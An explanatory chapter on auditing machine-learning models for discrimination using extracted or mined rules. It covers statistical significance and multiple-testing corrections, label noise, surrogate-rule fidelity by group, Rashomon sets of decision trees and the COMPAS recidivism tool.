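*Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents DiscriLens, a tool that mines a model's predictions for circumstances in which the risk difference between two groups exceeds a chosen threshold. It displays each result as a rule, laid out as a row of conditions, with a symbol showing how many people are affected and how often each group gets the favourable outcome. Clusters of dots show how the sets of people in different rows overlap.

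The researchers tested DiscriLens on 16 engineering postgraduates with machine learning experience. After a 20-minute tutorial, each participant used DiscriLens on one dataset and a more conventional display on another, which combined a diagram of overlapping shapes with a table they could search, sort and filter. Participants were faster with DiscriLens, and more accurate on every task except one, where the difference on the smaller dataset was not significant.

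These tasks measured how well people could read the display. One task was to find the person who would face the most discrimination, which has a correct answer once someone has defined discrimination. Participants did not have to decide whether a difference was justified. Participants in both conditions used figures, so the study doesn't show how much better they did than people who read only the rules.

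A separate demonstration shows that an audit's result can depend on how the analyst defines discrimination. A professor with more than ten years of teaching experience used DiscriLens to examine students' test scores. The tool suggested several attributes, including days absent, that could legitimately explain a difference between male and female students. The professor accepted these, and DiscriLens found no discrimination in the training data. When the professor removed days absent and one other attribute from the list, the tool found discriminatory cases. The professor warned that "two analysts might draw opposite conclusions" from the same data.

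Two studies from 2026 examine how such figures affect people's judgements. In one, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI system's recommendations, and with recommendations accompanied by information about bias. The bias information made their decisions fairer. But a random number generator produced that information, so the experiment tested how people respond to bias warnings, not whether a real audit would produce accurate ones.

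Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, found that information about how well a model performs for each group can also make people more willing to accept unequal outcomes. They showed 85 people a hypothetical medical decision. Participants preferred equal outcomes when the model performed equally well for each group, or when they had no information about its performance by group. When its performance differed, they judged models that preserved the difference as fairer, especially if the difference matched an imbalance in the training data. An auditor might see a shortage of data about one group as a defect to correct.

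None of these experiments compared readers given only a list of rules with readers given the same list plus group figures. The lender example shows that group figures can reveal a disadvantage that readers cannot see from the three rules alone. But figures alone would not have exposed the problem with the asthma rule. They would have shown that asthma patients got low risk scores and died less often, so the model would have looked accurate. The doctors saw the danger because they could read the rule and knew how hospitals treated those patients.

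### Language models as readers

A language model can bring some of this outside knowledge to an audit. In eight of the stroke models they tested, Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of an established risk factor so that, as in the asthma rule, it appeared to make a bad outcome less likely. GPT-6 Astra identified the reversed factor in 21 of 24 runs. Liu and Yang had given their comparison script a list of established risk factors, but GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself.

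GPT-6 Astra was much less reliable at identifying which surprising patterns were real. In the eight unaltered models, it listed 601 relationships as unexpected. Liu and Yang tested these on patients who had joined the stroke trial later and confirmed only 11%, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of attributes. A simple statistical search did better, at 28%, although its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. Among the relationships that also passed a test on the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% for GPT-6 Astra and 30% for the search.

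This kind of test can filter out noise, but it can't identify a harmful rule. The asthma pattern would probably have passed, because later asthma patients would also have survived more often as long as hospitals kept treating them the same way. An auditor still has to ask why a pattern exists and what would happen if people acted on it.

Language models can also read a model directly. Liu and Yang describe TalkToEBM, a tool that gives a language model the curves from the type of model Caruana and colleagues used in 2015. Its developers report that the language model can describe the curves, point out surprising patterns and suggest repairs, but they did not test whether those patterns held for new patients.

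Being able to run calculations may matter more than being able to read the rules. In an earlier study of simulated neural networks, Liu and Yang found that a language model with a calculation tool did equally well whether it could see a network's weights or only query the network. An auditor who gives a language model a list of rules should therefore also let it run them on realistic records that include each person's group. Without such records, neither the model nor a person can find the fault in the lender's three rules, because the rules don't show how many men and women have both a permanent job and savings.

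## When the rules are noisy

The asthma rule described a real pattern whose cause was outside the data, but some rules describe no real pattern. A rule may depend on a handful of people, fit the data by chance because a program tried millions of rules, or come from incorrect records. Adding more records makes chance patterns less likely, but it doesn't correct biased outcomes.

### Two older savers

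One rule that Ruggieri and colleagues mined from the German credit data has an extended lift of 9. Its context is people with large savings who had been in their jobs for one to four years. Only two of these 18 people had a bad rating, and they were also the only two over 52. The rule "if over 52, then bad rating" therefore has a confidence of 100% in this context, against 11% for the base rule.

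There are 153 ways to choose two people from 18. If age had nothing to do with the ratings, each pair would be equally likely to get the two bad ratings, so the chance that the two older people would get them is 1 in 153, or 0.65%. Researchers usually call a result significant if luck would produce it less than 5% of the time, so this rule would easily count as significant if it were the only one tested.

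But the program tested an enormous number of rules. The file has only 1,000 records, yet it yields these numbers of rules that name a protected group:

| Minimum support | People who must fit the whole rule | Rules that name a protected group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1.45 million |
| 0.5% | 5 | 6.4 million |
| 0.3% | 3 | 20 million |

The rule about the older savers isn't in any of these counts, because its support is only 0.2%. To find it, an auditor has to lower the minimum support further and search more rules. In 10,000 contexts like this one, each with two older people and two bad ratings among 18, luck would produce about 65 rules with a lift of 9. At the usual 5% significance level, up to about 72,500 of the 1.45 million rules could look significant by luck, even if the ratings were unrelated to anything in the file.

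Sorting by lift makes this worse, because the highest lifts tend to come from the fewest people. Ruggieri and colleagues report three rules with lifts of 2.39, 3.60 and 9, based on 11, 5 and 2 bad ratings respectively.

Rules that hold by chance also tend to occur in groups, because the same two savers will fit many longer rules that add a condition such as a telephone, a type of housing or a loan purpose. An auditor who sees 40 alarming rules about older people should check whether they all describe the same customers.

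### How uncertain a single gap is

An auditor can start by putting a confidence interval around each gap. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, were already testing their measures of discrimination for statistical significance in this way. More recently, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, proposed a test that adapts to the size of the group. For large groups, their 95% interval for the risk difference amounts to:

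(p1 − p2) ± 1.96 × √( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )

Suppose a lender refuses 40 of 100 minority applicants and 60 of 300 others. The gap in refusal rates is 20 points, and its confidence interval runs from about 9 to 31 points. With a tenth as many people, 4 of 10 against 6 of 30, the gap is still 20 points, but the interval runs from about −14 to 54 points, so the lender might even be favouring the minority.

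The formula is unreliable for small groups, so if any of the four cells (refused and approved, inside and outside the group) has fewer than 30 people, Ferrara and colleagues instead simulate many pairs of refusal rates compatible with the data and take the middle 95% of the differences.

They also calculate how large a group must be for an audit to show a disadvantage. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least six refusals to show one. If the model refuses 50%, the group needs at least nine. If it refuses 90%, a group of fewer than 35 can't show a disadvantage even if the model refuses every member.

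To see how much the choice of data matters, they split two datasets at random 20 times, each time training a model on two thirds of the data and checking the groups in the remaining third. For one small group in COMPAS, a file of Florida defendants, a fixed threshold of 10 points flagged discrimination in about half of the splits, while the new test never did. For a large group in the Adult census data, the new test found a significant gap below the 10-point threshold. But for another group the new test's result changed from split to split, so the test reduces this instability without removing it.

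A test that demands strong evidence puts small minorities at a disadvantage, because it will usually find no gap for a group of ten people even if one exists. An auditor should therefore report "too few people to tell" separately from "no gap found".

In a very large file, by contrast, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance, which takes more data. One of its simulations divides 1,000 people into 26 groups of about 38, with a tolerance of 0.25 on a score whose standard deviation is 1. A group's average then has a standard error of about 0.16, so even a single test needs an average above roughly 0.5 to show that the true value exceeds 0.25.

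### Correcting for the number of rules tested

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1.45 million rules, a result counts only if chance would produce it less than once in 29 million tries. No rule about the 18 savers could meet that standard. The most extreme pattern possible among them, with nine older people who all have bad ratings and nine younger people who all have good ones, would occur by chance once in 48,620 tries. A context needs at least 28 people before any pattern in it can meet the standard.

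Bonferroni is too strict for mined rules because many of them cover nearly the same people and are hardly separate tests. *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025) makes the same criticism and describes the usual alternative, a permutation method due to Westfall and Young. In the version that Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011), in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*, use, it works like this:

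1. Shuffle the outcomes, so that each person keeps their attributes but gets someone else's outcome. Any rule that now looks significant is a false alarm.
2. Calculate every rule's p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the condition and the outcome are unrelated. Note the smallest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Set the cut-off so that the smallest p-value falls below it in only 5% of the shuffles.

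On the German credit data, Liu and colleagues tested 13,064 rules that each covered at least 60 people. The Bonferroni correction gave a p-value cut-off of 0.0000038. The permutation method gave a cut-off of 0.0000183, which is almost five times as lenient.

A minimum confidence can't replace these tests. In the same file, 70% of people have a good rating. Among rules that predict a good rating, requiring a confidence of 85% would keep 834 rules with p-values above 0.0001, which fail both corrections. Requiring 90% would remove 247 rules with p-values below 0.000001, which pass both.

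A third approach, the holdout method, mines rules in one half of the data and tests the promising ones in the other half. The correction only has to cover the rules being tested, so the cut-off is far less strict, but each half contains only half the people. The rule about the two older savers could not pass, however the data were split. If both savers are in the first half, the second has nobody to test the rule on. If both are in the second half, the program never proposes the rule. If there is one in each, neither half has enough evidence.

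Liu and colleagues measured what each method misses by hiding one real rule in 100 artificial datasets of 2,000 records each. The rule covered 400 records in each dataset. Half of all records had the outcome, so a confidence of 50% would mean no effect.

| Method | Finds a rule with 55% confidence | With 60% | With 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Always | Always | Always |
| Permutation | Never | Almost always | Always |
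| Bonferroni | Never | In 44 of 100 datasets | Always |
| Holdout | Never | Less often than Bonferroni | Always |

Without a correction, every dataset also produced false rules, but applying one meant that a ten-point effect on 400 people could be missed and a five-point effect always was. When the hidden rule had a confidence of 70%, the permutation method also produced at least one false rule in half of the datasets, although usually only about one.

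Holstege and colleagues found the same trade-off when they checked the clustering method they had used on DUO's scores. They simulated 1,000 people in five clusters with no real differences between them. Large differences still appeared in the data used to form the clusters, but disappeared in data the program had not seen. Testing several clusters without the Bonferroni correction still gave too many false alarms. Adding the correction reduced these to 5% or less but made real differences harder to detect.

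An auditor who will investigate every flagged rule can tolerate some false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged rules, rather than trying to prevent them all. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/n, the second with 5% × 2/n and so on, where n is the number of tests. It then flags every rule up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.2 and 0.6, it flags three rules, while Bonferroni flags one. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this method to flag individual subgroups. Liu and colleagues found that the computationally intensive permutations added almost nothing for this purpose.

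All of these corrections depend on testing the right thing, which for an audit is how a rule compares with its base rule. Liu and colleagues test whether the whole condition is related to the outcome, so "if over 52 and no checking account, then bad rating" could pass because of the missing checking account alone. They mention an earlier method by Webb that compares each rule with shorter versions of itself, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

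Developers who try to remove every gap they measure can make matters worse. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) found that training methods that penalise gaps between small subgroups fit sampling noise. The paper's method penalises only the part of a gap that chance is unlikely to explain, though it doesn't yet correct for the number of subgroups.

### Writing the rules down before seeing the data

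The easiest way to reduce the number of tests is to ask fewer questions. If an auditor had written down at most seven questions in advance, including one about older savers, the 1-in-153 result would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction.

Rass and Dallinger (2025), in *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, turn this idea into a method for checking training data:

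1. Experts write if-then rules before they look at the data. The rules can use vague terms such as "high income", which the experts define.
2. A program turns each rule, or set of rules, into a function of a person's attributes.
3. A regression estimates how strongly each function is related to the recorded outcome.
4. The experts look at which relationships are significant, and at their signs. A negative sign means that the data contradict the rule, because of either a badly defined term or faulty labels.

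If two rules with the same condition and opposite conclusions are both significant, the people who labelled the data may have understood the task differently from one another. An auditor could test a rule such as "if no credit history and minority, then refuse".

An auditor who writes down the rules to test in advance will miss any they haven't thought of, and mining is meant to find those. The auditor can instead mine first and test afterwards, as Romei and colleagues did, but a fair test needs records that weren't used in the mining.

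### Random errors in the labels

So far we have assumed that the outcomes in the file are correct. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reports that about 5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong.

Random errors hide discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of a minority and 20% of everyone else. If 5% of the decisions in the file are reversed at random, the rates become 41% and 23%. If 25% are reversed, they become 45% and 35%, which halves the gap and lowers the risk ratio from 2 to 1.3. The effect is larger when the outcome is rare. With true rates of 4% and 2%, an error rate of only 5% lowers the ratio from 2 to about 1.3.

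A rule miner averages over many records, which gives it some protection against errors. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) tested this on rules about who may use which resources. It measured the rules' F1 score, which combines the share of correct permissions they find with the share of permissions they give that are correct. On the cases the rules covered, the score fell from 0.93 without errors to 0.62 with 25% errors. At 15% errors, the rules clearly beat a conventional learned model in only one of that model's four configurations, although they wrongly withheld fewer permissions in all four. The protection therefore holds only for a certain range of error rates and depends on what the rules are compared with.

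A learner that must reproduce every record, such as LFIT, has no such protection. Suppose a lender refused all 40 applicants without a credit history, but a clerk entered one of them as granted. A rule miner would report "if no credit history, then refuse" with a confidence of 97.5%. LFIT would have to give up that rule, provided nobody else had exactly the same attributes as the misrecorded applicant. If that applicant was a majority member from the north with a high income, LFIT could replace the rule with three narrower ones:

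- If no credit history and south, then refuse.
- If no credit history and low income, then refuse.
- If no credit history and minority, then refuse.

A single typing error has tripled the number of rules, and one of them now refers to a protected group, even though the lender treated everyone without a credit history the same.

Random errors also harm individuals in ways that averages don't show. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that a model trained on noisy labels can do well overall while subjecting people to a "lottery of mistakes". To estimate who is at risk, they train models on many plausible corrected versions of the data. An auditor could adapt this method by mining rules from each version and trusting mainly those that keep reappearing.

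### Biased labels and mislabelled columns

Errors that fall mostly on one group produce clear rules rather than blurred ones. The COMPAS dataset is supposed to show who reoffended, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains that its labels record who was arrested again, which also depends on where the police patrol.

Suppose 30% of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, and the police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the south but only 50% in the north. The recorded re-arrest rates will be 24% and 15%. With 100 defendants from each district, the 95% confidence interval for the gap includes zero. With 1,000 from each, it runs from about 5.5 to 12.5 points, so a rule that rates southern defendants as more dangerous would be statistically significant, even though the districts differ only in policing. To find this problem, an auditor needs to know how the labels were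 produced. Splitting the data or shuffling the outcomes won't reveal it, because the recorded rates do differ, and neither will a fairness measure calculated from the same labels.

Statistical tests also can't detect wrong column descriptions, and the German credit data contain several. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version, explains that single men and non-single women share a code, so nobody can tell the sexes apart. The rules about "non-single women" that Ruggieri and colleagues mined from the original file therefore describe a mixture of men and women. The code for foreign workers was also reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. These mistakes change whom a rule is about without changing its lift. They don't affect the rule about older savers, because it depends on age.

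### Outcomes that nobody observed

The corrected documentation also shows that a "bad rating" means the borrower did not comply with the loan contract. Everyone in the file got a loan, so rules mined from it describe who repaid, not whom the bank refused. The file also contains a far larger share of bad loans than the bank really had, which inflates the confidence of every rule that predicts one.

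Missing outcomes of this kind are called selective labels. Nobody knows whether the applicants a lender refused would have repaid. Here is an invented lender that had the same default rate in both age groups:

| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Got a loan | 60 | 90 |
| Defaulted | 12 (20% of loans) | 18 (20% of loans) |
| Default rate if all refused applicants had repaid | 12% | 18% |
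| Default rate if all refused applicants had defaulted | 52% | 28% |

The lender refused four times as many older applicants as younger ones. Its records can't show whether the refusals were justified, because they are consistent with older people being either safer borrowers or much riskier ones. The records may even mislead a program that learns from them. If the lender accepted only the safest older applicants, those borrowers would default less often than the younger ones, and the program would learn that older borrowers are safer, even though this might not be true of the applicants the lender refused.

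DUO had the same problem on a larger scale. Holstege and colleagues note that it had reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the two years they studied, or about 1%. They therefore audited the risk scores rather than whether the scores were correct. A larger dataset or a stricter test would not supply the missing outcomes. A lender could obtain some of them by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses.

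### Learning the rules again from a different sample

Noise also affects which rules a program learns, and an auditor who reads a single tree can't see that. The lender with ten past applicants shows how sensitive a tree can be. If CART may use the group column, the best first question about the lender's decisions is credit history, with an impurity of 0.32, followed by group with 0.40. Leaving out a single applicant often changes this:

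| Applicant left out | Best first question |
|---|---|
| None | Credit history |
| 1, 3, 4 or 5 | Credit history |
| 2 | Income |
| 6 or 7 | Credit history and group tie |
| 8 | Credit history and district tie |
| 9 or 10 | Credit history and income tie |

Credit history comes out clearly first in only four of the ten cases. Larger files are less sensitive, but closely correlated attributes can still swap places. In an audit, these attributes are often membership in a protected group and its proxies.

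To measure stability, an auditor can use the bootstrap, which draws a new file of the same size from the old one, so that some records appear more than once and others not at all:

1. Draw several hundred such files.
2. Learn the rules again from each one.
3. Count how often each rule comes back.
4. Compare the people whom each version refuses, since differently worded rules can have the same effect.

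One possible draw contains applicants 4 and 10 twice and omits 5 and 7. If CART is limited to one split, it now learns "if minority, then refuse; otherwise, grant" instead of "if no credit history, then refuse; otherwise, grant". The two rules agree on seven of the original ten applicants. Of the six applicants refused by at least one rule, only three are refused by both. An auditor would report direct discrimination only if they happened to read the first rule.

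When surrogate rules are unstable, the auditor has a reason to send the model more cases, which taklittle effort and introduces no wrong labels. Instability in a rule learned from past records is instead a reason to doubt that the lender followed the rule.

Once a model is finished, it will apply a rule however weak the evidence for it was. If the lender retrains the model every month, each new version needs its own audit. If a version had learned the rule about older savers, it would turn down every applicant over 52 with the same savings and time in the job, and the lender would have to justify that disadvantage with the records of two customers.

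## When the rules leave out part of what the model does

Rule extraction can miss real patterns as well as turn noise into rules. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 360 of the men and 40 of the women earn more than €30,000. The lender's opaque model approves everyone above that income except women who have taken a career break. Ten of the 40 higher-earning women have taken one, so the model refuses them, although it would have approved men in the same position. An auditor extracts the surrogate rules "if income above €30,000, then approve; otherwise, refuse", which leave out the exception.

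Surrogate rules and rules mined from past decisions can leave out part of what the model does. This can't happen when the rules are the model, because they make every decision.

### How a pattern gets lost

The missing rule is "if woman, income above €30,000 and career break, then refuse". It would be right about all ten people it covers, but a program could fail to produce it for several reasons.

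Most programs prune their rules, which means removing those that add little accuracy. One common way is to give each set of rules a score, where lower is better:

score = share of wrong answers + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty each rule adds to the score. The exception corrects 10 of 1,000 answers, which lowers the score by 0.01. If λ is 0.02, the penalty is larger than that improvement, so the program leaves the rule out. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) present CORELS, a program that finds the rule list with the lowest possible score. They prove that every rule in such a list, apart from the default rule, must correctly classify at least a fraction λ of the records. When they used it to predict reoffending, λ was 0.005 and each training file held about 6,200 defendants, so a rule had to be right about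 more than 30 people.

A minimum support has a similar effect. The exception has a support of 1%, so a miner with a minimum of 2% never evaluates it.

Coarse categories can hide a pattern too. If the auditor's table shows only whether someone has a job, no rule can include career breaks. The data on defendants originally had three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. Angelino and colleagues divided the youngest band further, which let CORELS find lists with one rule for men aged 18 to 20 and another for people aged 21 or 22. But everyone over 45 stayed in one band, so no list could treat people of 70 differently from people of 50.

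The auditor's data may lack features that the model uses. For example, the model may read about career breaks in applicants' CVs, while the auditor has only a table of incomes and ages. The rule extractor then uses the column that most closely tracks the missing feature. This can also lead to a false accusation. If a model penalises career breaks equally in men and women, but the auditor's table records only sex and not career breaks, the extracted rules may appear to penalise women because more women have taken a break.

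The form of the rules also matters. Angelino and colleagues allowed at most two conditions per rule, but the exception needs three. Many extractors compare one column at a time with a fixed value, so they can only approximate a condition such as "loan more than four times income". Models that add up points are particularly hard to translate into rules. If a model refuses anyone who fails at least five of ten checks, an exact set of refusal rules needs one rule for every combination of five checks, or 252 rules.

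### Why small intersecting groups disappear first

Each characteristic added to the description of a group makes the group smaller, but the price of a rule stays the same. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to correct the answers for at least five of 1,000 applicants. Suppose a fifth of the 100 women belong to an ethnic minority, and a fifth of those are over 50:

| Group | Members | Share of members whose answers a rule must correct |
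|---|---|---|
| Women | 100 | 5% |
| Minority women | 20 | 25% |
| Minority women over 50 | 4 | Impossible |

The model could refuse every minority woman over 50, and the best list would still contain no rule specifically about them. Adding more records doesn't help if the groups keep the same proportions, because λ is a share of the records. With a million applicants, this group would have 4,000 members and still couldn't have its own rule.

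In the data on defendants, Native Americans made up less than 0.3% of the file and Asian defendants less than 0.5%. Angelino and colleagues merged both groups into "Other", but even as separate categories they too would have been too small for a rule of their own. Each rule was also limited to two conditions, so no single rule could be specifically about young Black women.

An auditor can lower λ, but this produces more rules and more noise. The auditor can also extract rules from the model's decisions on one group at a time, as in IFAC. The ten refusals are 10% of the 100 women's records, compared with 1% of all records, so the exception is worth including even when λ is 0.02.

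### 99% fidelity overall, 90% for women

The surrogate rules in the example agree with the model on 990 of the 1,000 applicants. All ten disagreements concern women:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rules approve | 360 (40%) | 40 (40%) | 400 |
| Model approves | 360 (40%) | 30 (30%) | 390 |
| Fidelity | 100% | 90% | 99% |

The rules have a disparate impact ratio of 1.00, but the model has a ratio of 0.75, which is below the usual warning level. The difference would be larger for a stricter lender. If only 180 men and 20 women had the required income, and the model still refused ten of those women, its ratio would be 0.50 and the fidelity of the rules would still be 99%.

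The number of disagreements limits how misleading the rules can be. Let u be the share of women whom only the rules approve, and v the share whom only the model approves. The rules' approval rate for women is then higher than the model's by u − v. The disagreement rate for women is u + v, and u − v can't be larger than that in either direction. The same is true for men, so:

difference between the model's gap and the rules' gap ≤ disagreement rate for men + disagreement rate for women

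The "gap" here is the men's approval rate minus the women's. Someone who knows only the overall fidelity can still limit each group's disagreement rate, because the worst case is that every disagreement falls in that group:

disagreement rate for a group ≤ overall disagreement rate / the group's share of applicants

For women this is 0.01 / 0.1, or 10%, and for men it is 0.01 / 0.9, or 1.1%. They can't both reach their maximum at once, because each disagreement concerns only one person. The rules' gap can therefore be wrong by at most 10 points, and in the example it is wrong by exactly that much.

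| Women's share of applicants | Largest possible error in the gap at 99% fidelity | Fidelity that limits the error to 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points | 99% |
| 10% | 10 points | 99.8% |
| 2% | 50 points | 99.96% |

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove the exact relationship behind this bound in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. The two gaps differ by the difference between the groups' average errors, with wrong approvals counted as positive and wrong refusals as negative. Equal fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee that the rules show the correct gap. If the rules wrongly approve 5% of women and wrongly refuse 5% of men, their fidelity is 95% for both groups, but their gap is wrong by 10 points. If they wrongly approve 5% of each group, their gap is correct.

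An auditor should therefore report, for each group:

- the number of people and the fidelity of the rules;
- how many people only the rules approve, and how many only the model approves;
- the model's own approval rate next to the rules' rate.

An auditor with access to the model and each person's group can calculate the model's gap directly and doesn't need the bound. The bound is useful to someone who receives only a set of rules and a fidelity figure, such as a regulator reading a company's report.

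Measured fidelity also depends on the sample. If the auditor tests the rules on 100 of the 1,000 applicants, chosen at random, there is about a one in three chance that the sample includes none of the ten women, in which case the measured fidelity would be 100%. The auditor would do better to test the rules on a large number of women. The auditor should also read the cases on which the rules and the model disagree. Here those cases are ten women with good incomes and career breaks, which shows the problem more clearly than the fidelity percentage does.

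### Measured differences between groups

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity by group on four datasets. They trained a neural network on half of each dataset and fitted a small decision tree to its answers on another 30%. Neither the network nor the tree could use the protected characteristic. These are the results on records that the researchers had held back, averaged over five runs:

| What the network predicts | Groups | Average difference in fidelity between groups | Worst group compared with everyone |
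|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult) | Men and women | 3.4 points | 1.1 points lower |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 7.4 points | 11.5 points lower |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 2.0 points | 1.1 points lower |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 2.3 points | 0.9 points lower |

For the bar exam, a reader who knew only the overall fidelity would overestimate it by 11.5 points for one racial group.

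The group with the lowest fidelity isn't always the smallest. In the Adult data, the lower-fidelity sex falls short of the overall figure by about a third of the difference between the sexes. That group therefore makes up about two-thirds of the file, so it must be the men. This is probably because the network predicts a low income for most women, which is easy for a tree to copy.

The direction of the errors also matters. When the researchers replaced the network that predicted reoffending with a logistic regression, the tree's fidelity differed by only 0.1 points between the two racial groups, but its average error differed by 1.2 points. In the Adult data, the tree's fidelity to the network differed more between groups than its average error did, by 3.4 points compared with 0.5.

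Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the differences by repeating records from smaller groups while fitting the trees. This did not work reliably, and in one case it made the difference much larger. Making the network fairer worked better for the bar exam, where the average difference fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the network's predictions became worse. An auditor can't use that remedy, since it changes the model under audit. The researchers did not check intersecting groups, whose members the rules are most likely to miss, because the samples were too small.

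Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, studied explanations that rank the features behind a single prediction. They made small random changes to the features outside an explanation's top five, which should hardly change the model's prediction if the explanation is faithful. The size of the change in prediction differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and explanation method, and seven of those 11 involved neural networks. Across all their measures of explanation quality, 30 of 162 comparisons were significant, while chance alone would produce about eight. The study didn't test extracted rules, so these figures don't show how often such rules have the same problem.

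An auditor could adapt the test to rules by changing only attributes that the rules leave out. In the loan example, if the auditor added a career break to the applications of the 30 women whom the model approved, the model would refuse all 30, although the rules predict no change.

Later work does not always report fidelity by group. Sabbatini warns that the PSyKE heatmap depends on the "quality and completeness" of the extracted rules, but gives only one fidelity figure for each set of rules. For the Adult rules, that figure was 0.91. At that fidelity, the gap between men and women could be wrong by up to 27 points if women make up a third of the data.

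### Different rules that fit equally well

So far the question has been what one set of rules leaves out. Another set may fit just as well and leave out something else. The lender with ten past applicants provides an example. Suppose a program scores each decision tree by its share of wrong answers plus 0.1 for every leaf, which is an end point where the tree gives a decision. Three trees tie for the best score, 0.4:

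| Tree | Leaves | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about credit history | 2 | 2 of 10 | 0.2 + 0.2 |
| Asks about credit history, then group | 3 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 + 0.3 |
| Asks about group, then credit history | 3 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 + 0.3 |

The first tree refuses everyone without a credit history. The other two make identical decisions and refuse only minority applicants without a credit history. An auditor would find direct discrimination in either of those two trees but not in the first. A program that returns a single tree might choose among the three based on something as arbitrary as the order of the columns.

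Researchers call a collection of models that are nearly as good as the best one a Rashomon set. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, present TreeFARMS, the first program to list every such tree. It works like this:

1. It finds the best score that any tree can achieve.
2. It adds a tolerance chosen by the user. With a best score of 0.4 and a tolerance of 10%, a tree qualifies if its score is at most 0.44.
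3. It builds trees one question at a time. For each unfinished tree, it works out the best score the tree could still reach, counting the errors already made and the leaves already added. It also counts errors that no question can prevent, because people with identical attributes had different outcomes.
4. If even that score is above the limit, it discards the unfinished tree and everything that could grow from it.
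5. It stores each part that several trees share only once, which saves a great deal of memory.

The fourth step makes the search possible. With ten yes-or-no attributes and at most four questions on any path, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. In the lender's case, the program can immediately discard every tree with five or more leaves, because the penalty for their leaves alone is at least 0.5.

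Relearning rules from different samples finds only a small part of the set of near-best rules. On one small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-best trees in 46 seconds. Methods that refitted trees to different parts of the data found about 20,000 distinct trees, most of which weren't near-best. A bootstrap can therefore show that a rule is unstable, but a good alternative may exist even if the bootstrap doesn't find one.

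An auditor can't read 100 million trees but can count how many of them use a protected characteristic. Xin and colleagues also calculate the lowest and highest importance of each attribute across the whole set, where importance is roughly how much a tree relies on the attribute for its accuracy. Every good small tree relies on gender to describe the decisions if the lowest value for gender is well above zero, and none does if the highest value is close to zero. If the range starts at zero and ends high, as it does for group in the three trees above, the data alone can't settle whether the decisions depend on the attribute.

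The complete set can also replace some stability tests. Xin and colleagues prove that if the tolerance is wide enough, the set contains the tree that would be best after a given number of records are removed. If the best score is 0.4, a tolerance of 5% covers the removal of any 1% of the records. All of this applies only to small trees that use recorded attributes, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing columns.

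### What a short list without race shows about COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its secret formula uses answers to a questionnaire with more than 130 items. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and later criminal records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and argued that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

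Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on 6,907 of these defendants to predict who would face a new charge within two years. One of the resulting lists was:

1. If aged 18 to 20 and male, then predict reoffending.
2. If aged 21 or 22 with two or three earlier offences, then predict reoffending.
3. If more than three earlier offences, then predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

Such lists were right 66.5% of the time on defendants held back for testing, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. CORELS could have used race, but none of the best lists in ten runs did. A model can therefore predict these outcomes about as accurately as COMPAS without using race, though this doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race.

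CORELS learned its lists from what the defendants later did, not from their COMPAS scores, so the lists are not surrogate rules for COMPAS. Two models with the same accuracy can also make very different decisions. Given only these two accuracy figures, the list's predictions could differ from COMPAS's for as few as 0.5% of defendants, or for as many as 67.5% if the two never misclassified the same defendant.

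The lists left out race but, like COMPAS, they still wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues suggest that this is because the Black defendants in the file were younger on average and had longer criminal records.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that COMPAS uses race because an accurate imitation of it does. ProPublica fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores and found that race had a significant effect after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, replicated this result but rejected the conclusion. One problem is that ProPublica assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score. Rudin and colleagues found that the lowest general risk score at each age fell by 0.056 points per year up to about age 33, by 0.032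 up to 50 and by 0.021 after that. A straight line underestimates the scores of the youngest defendants. Since more of them were Black, the regression could compensate by adding points for race.

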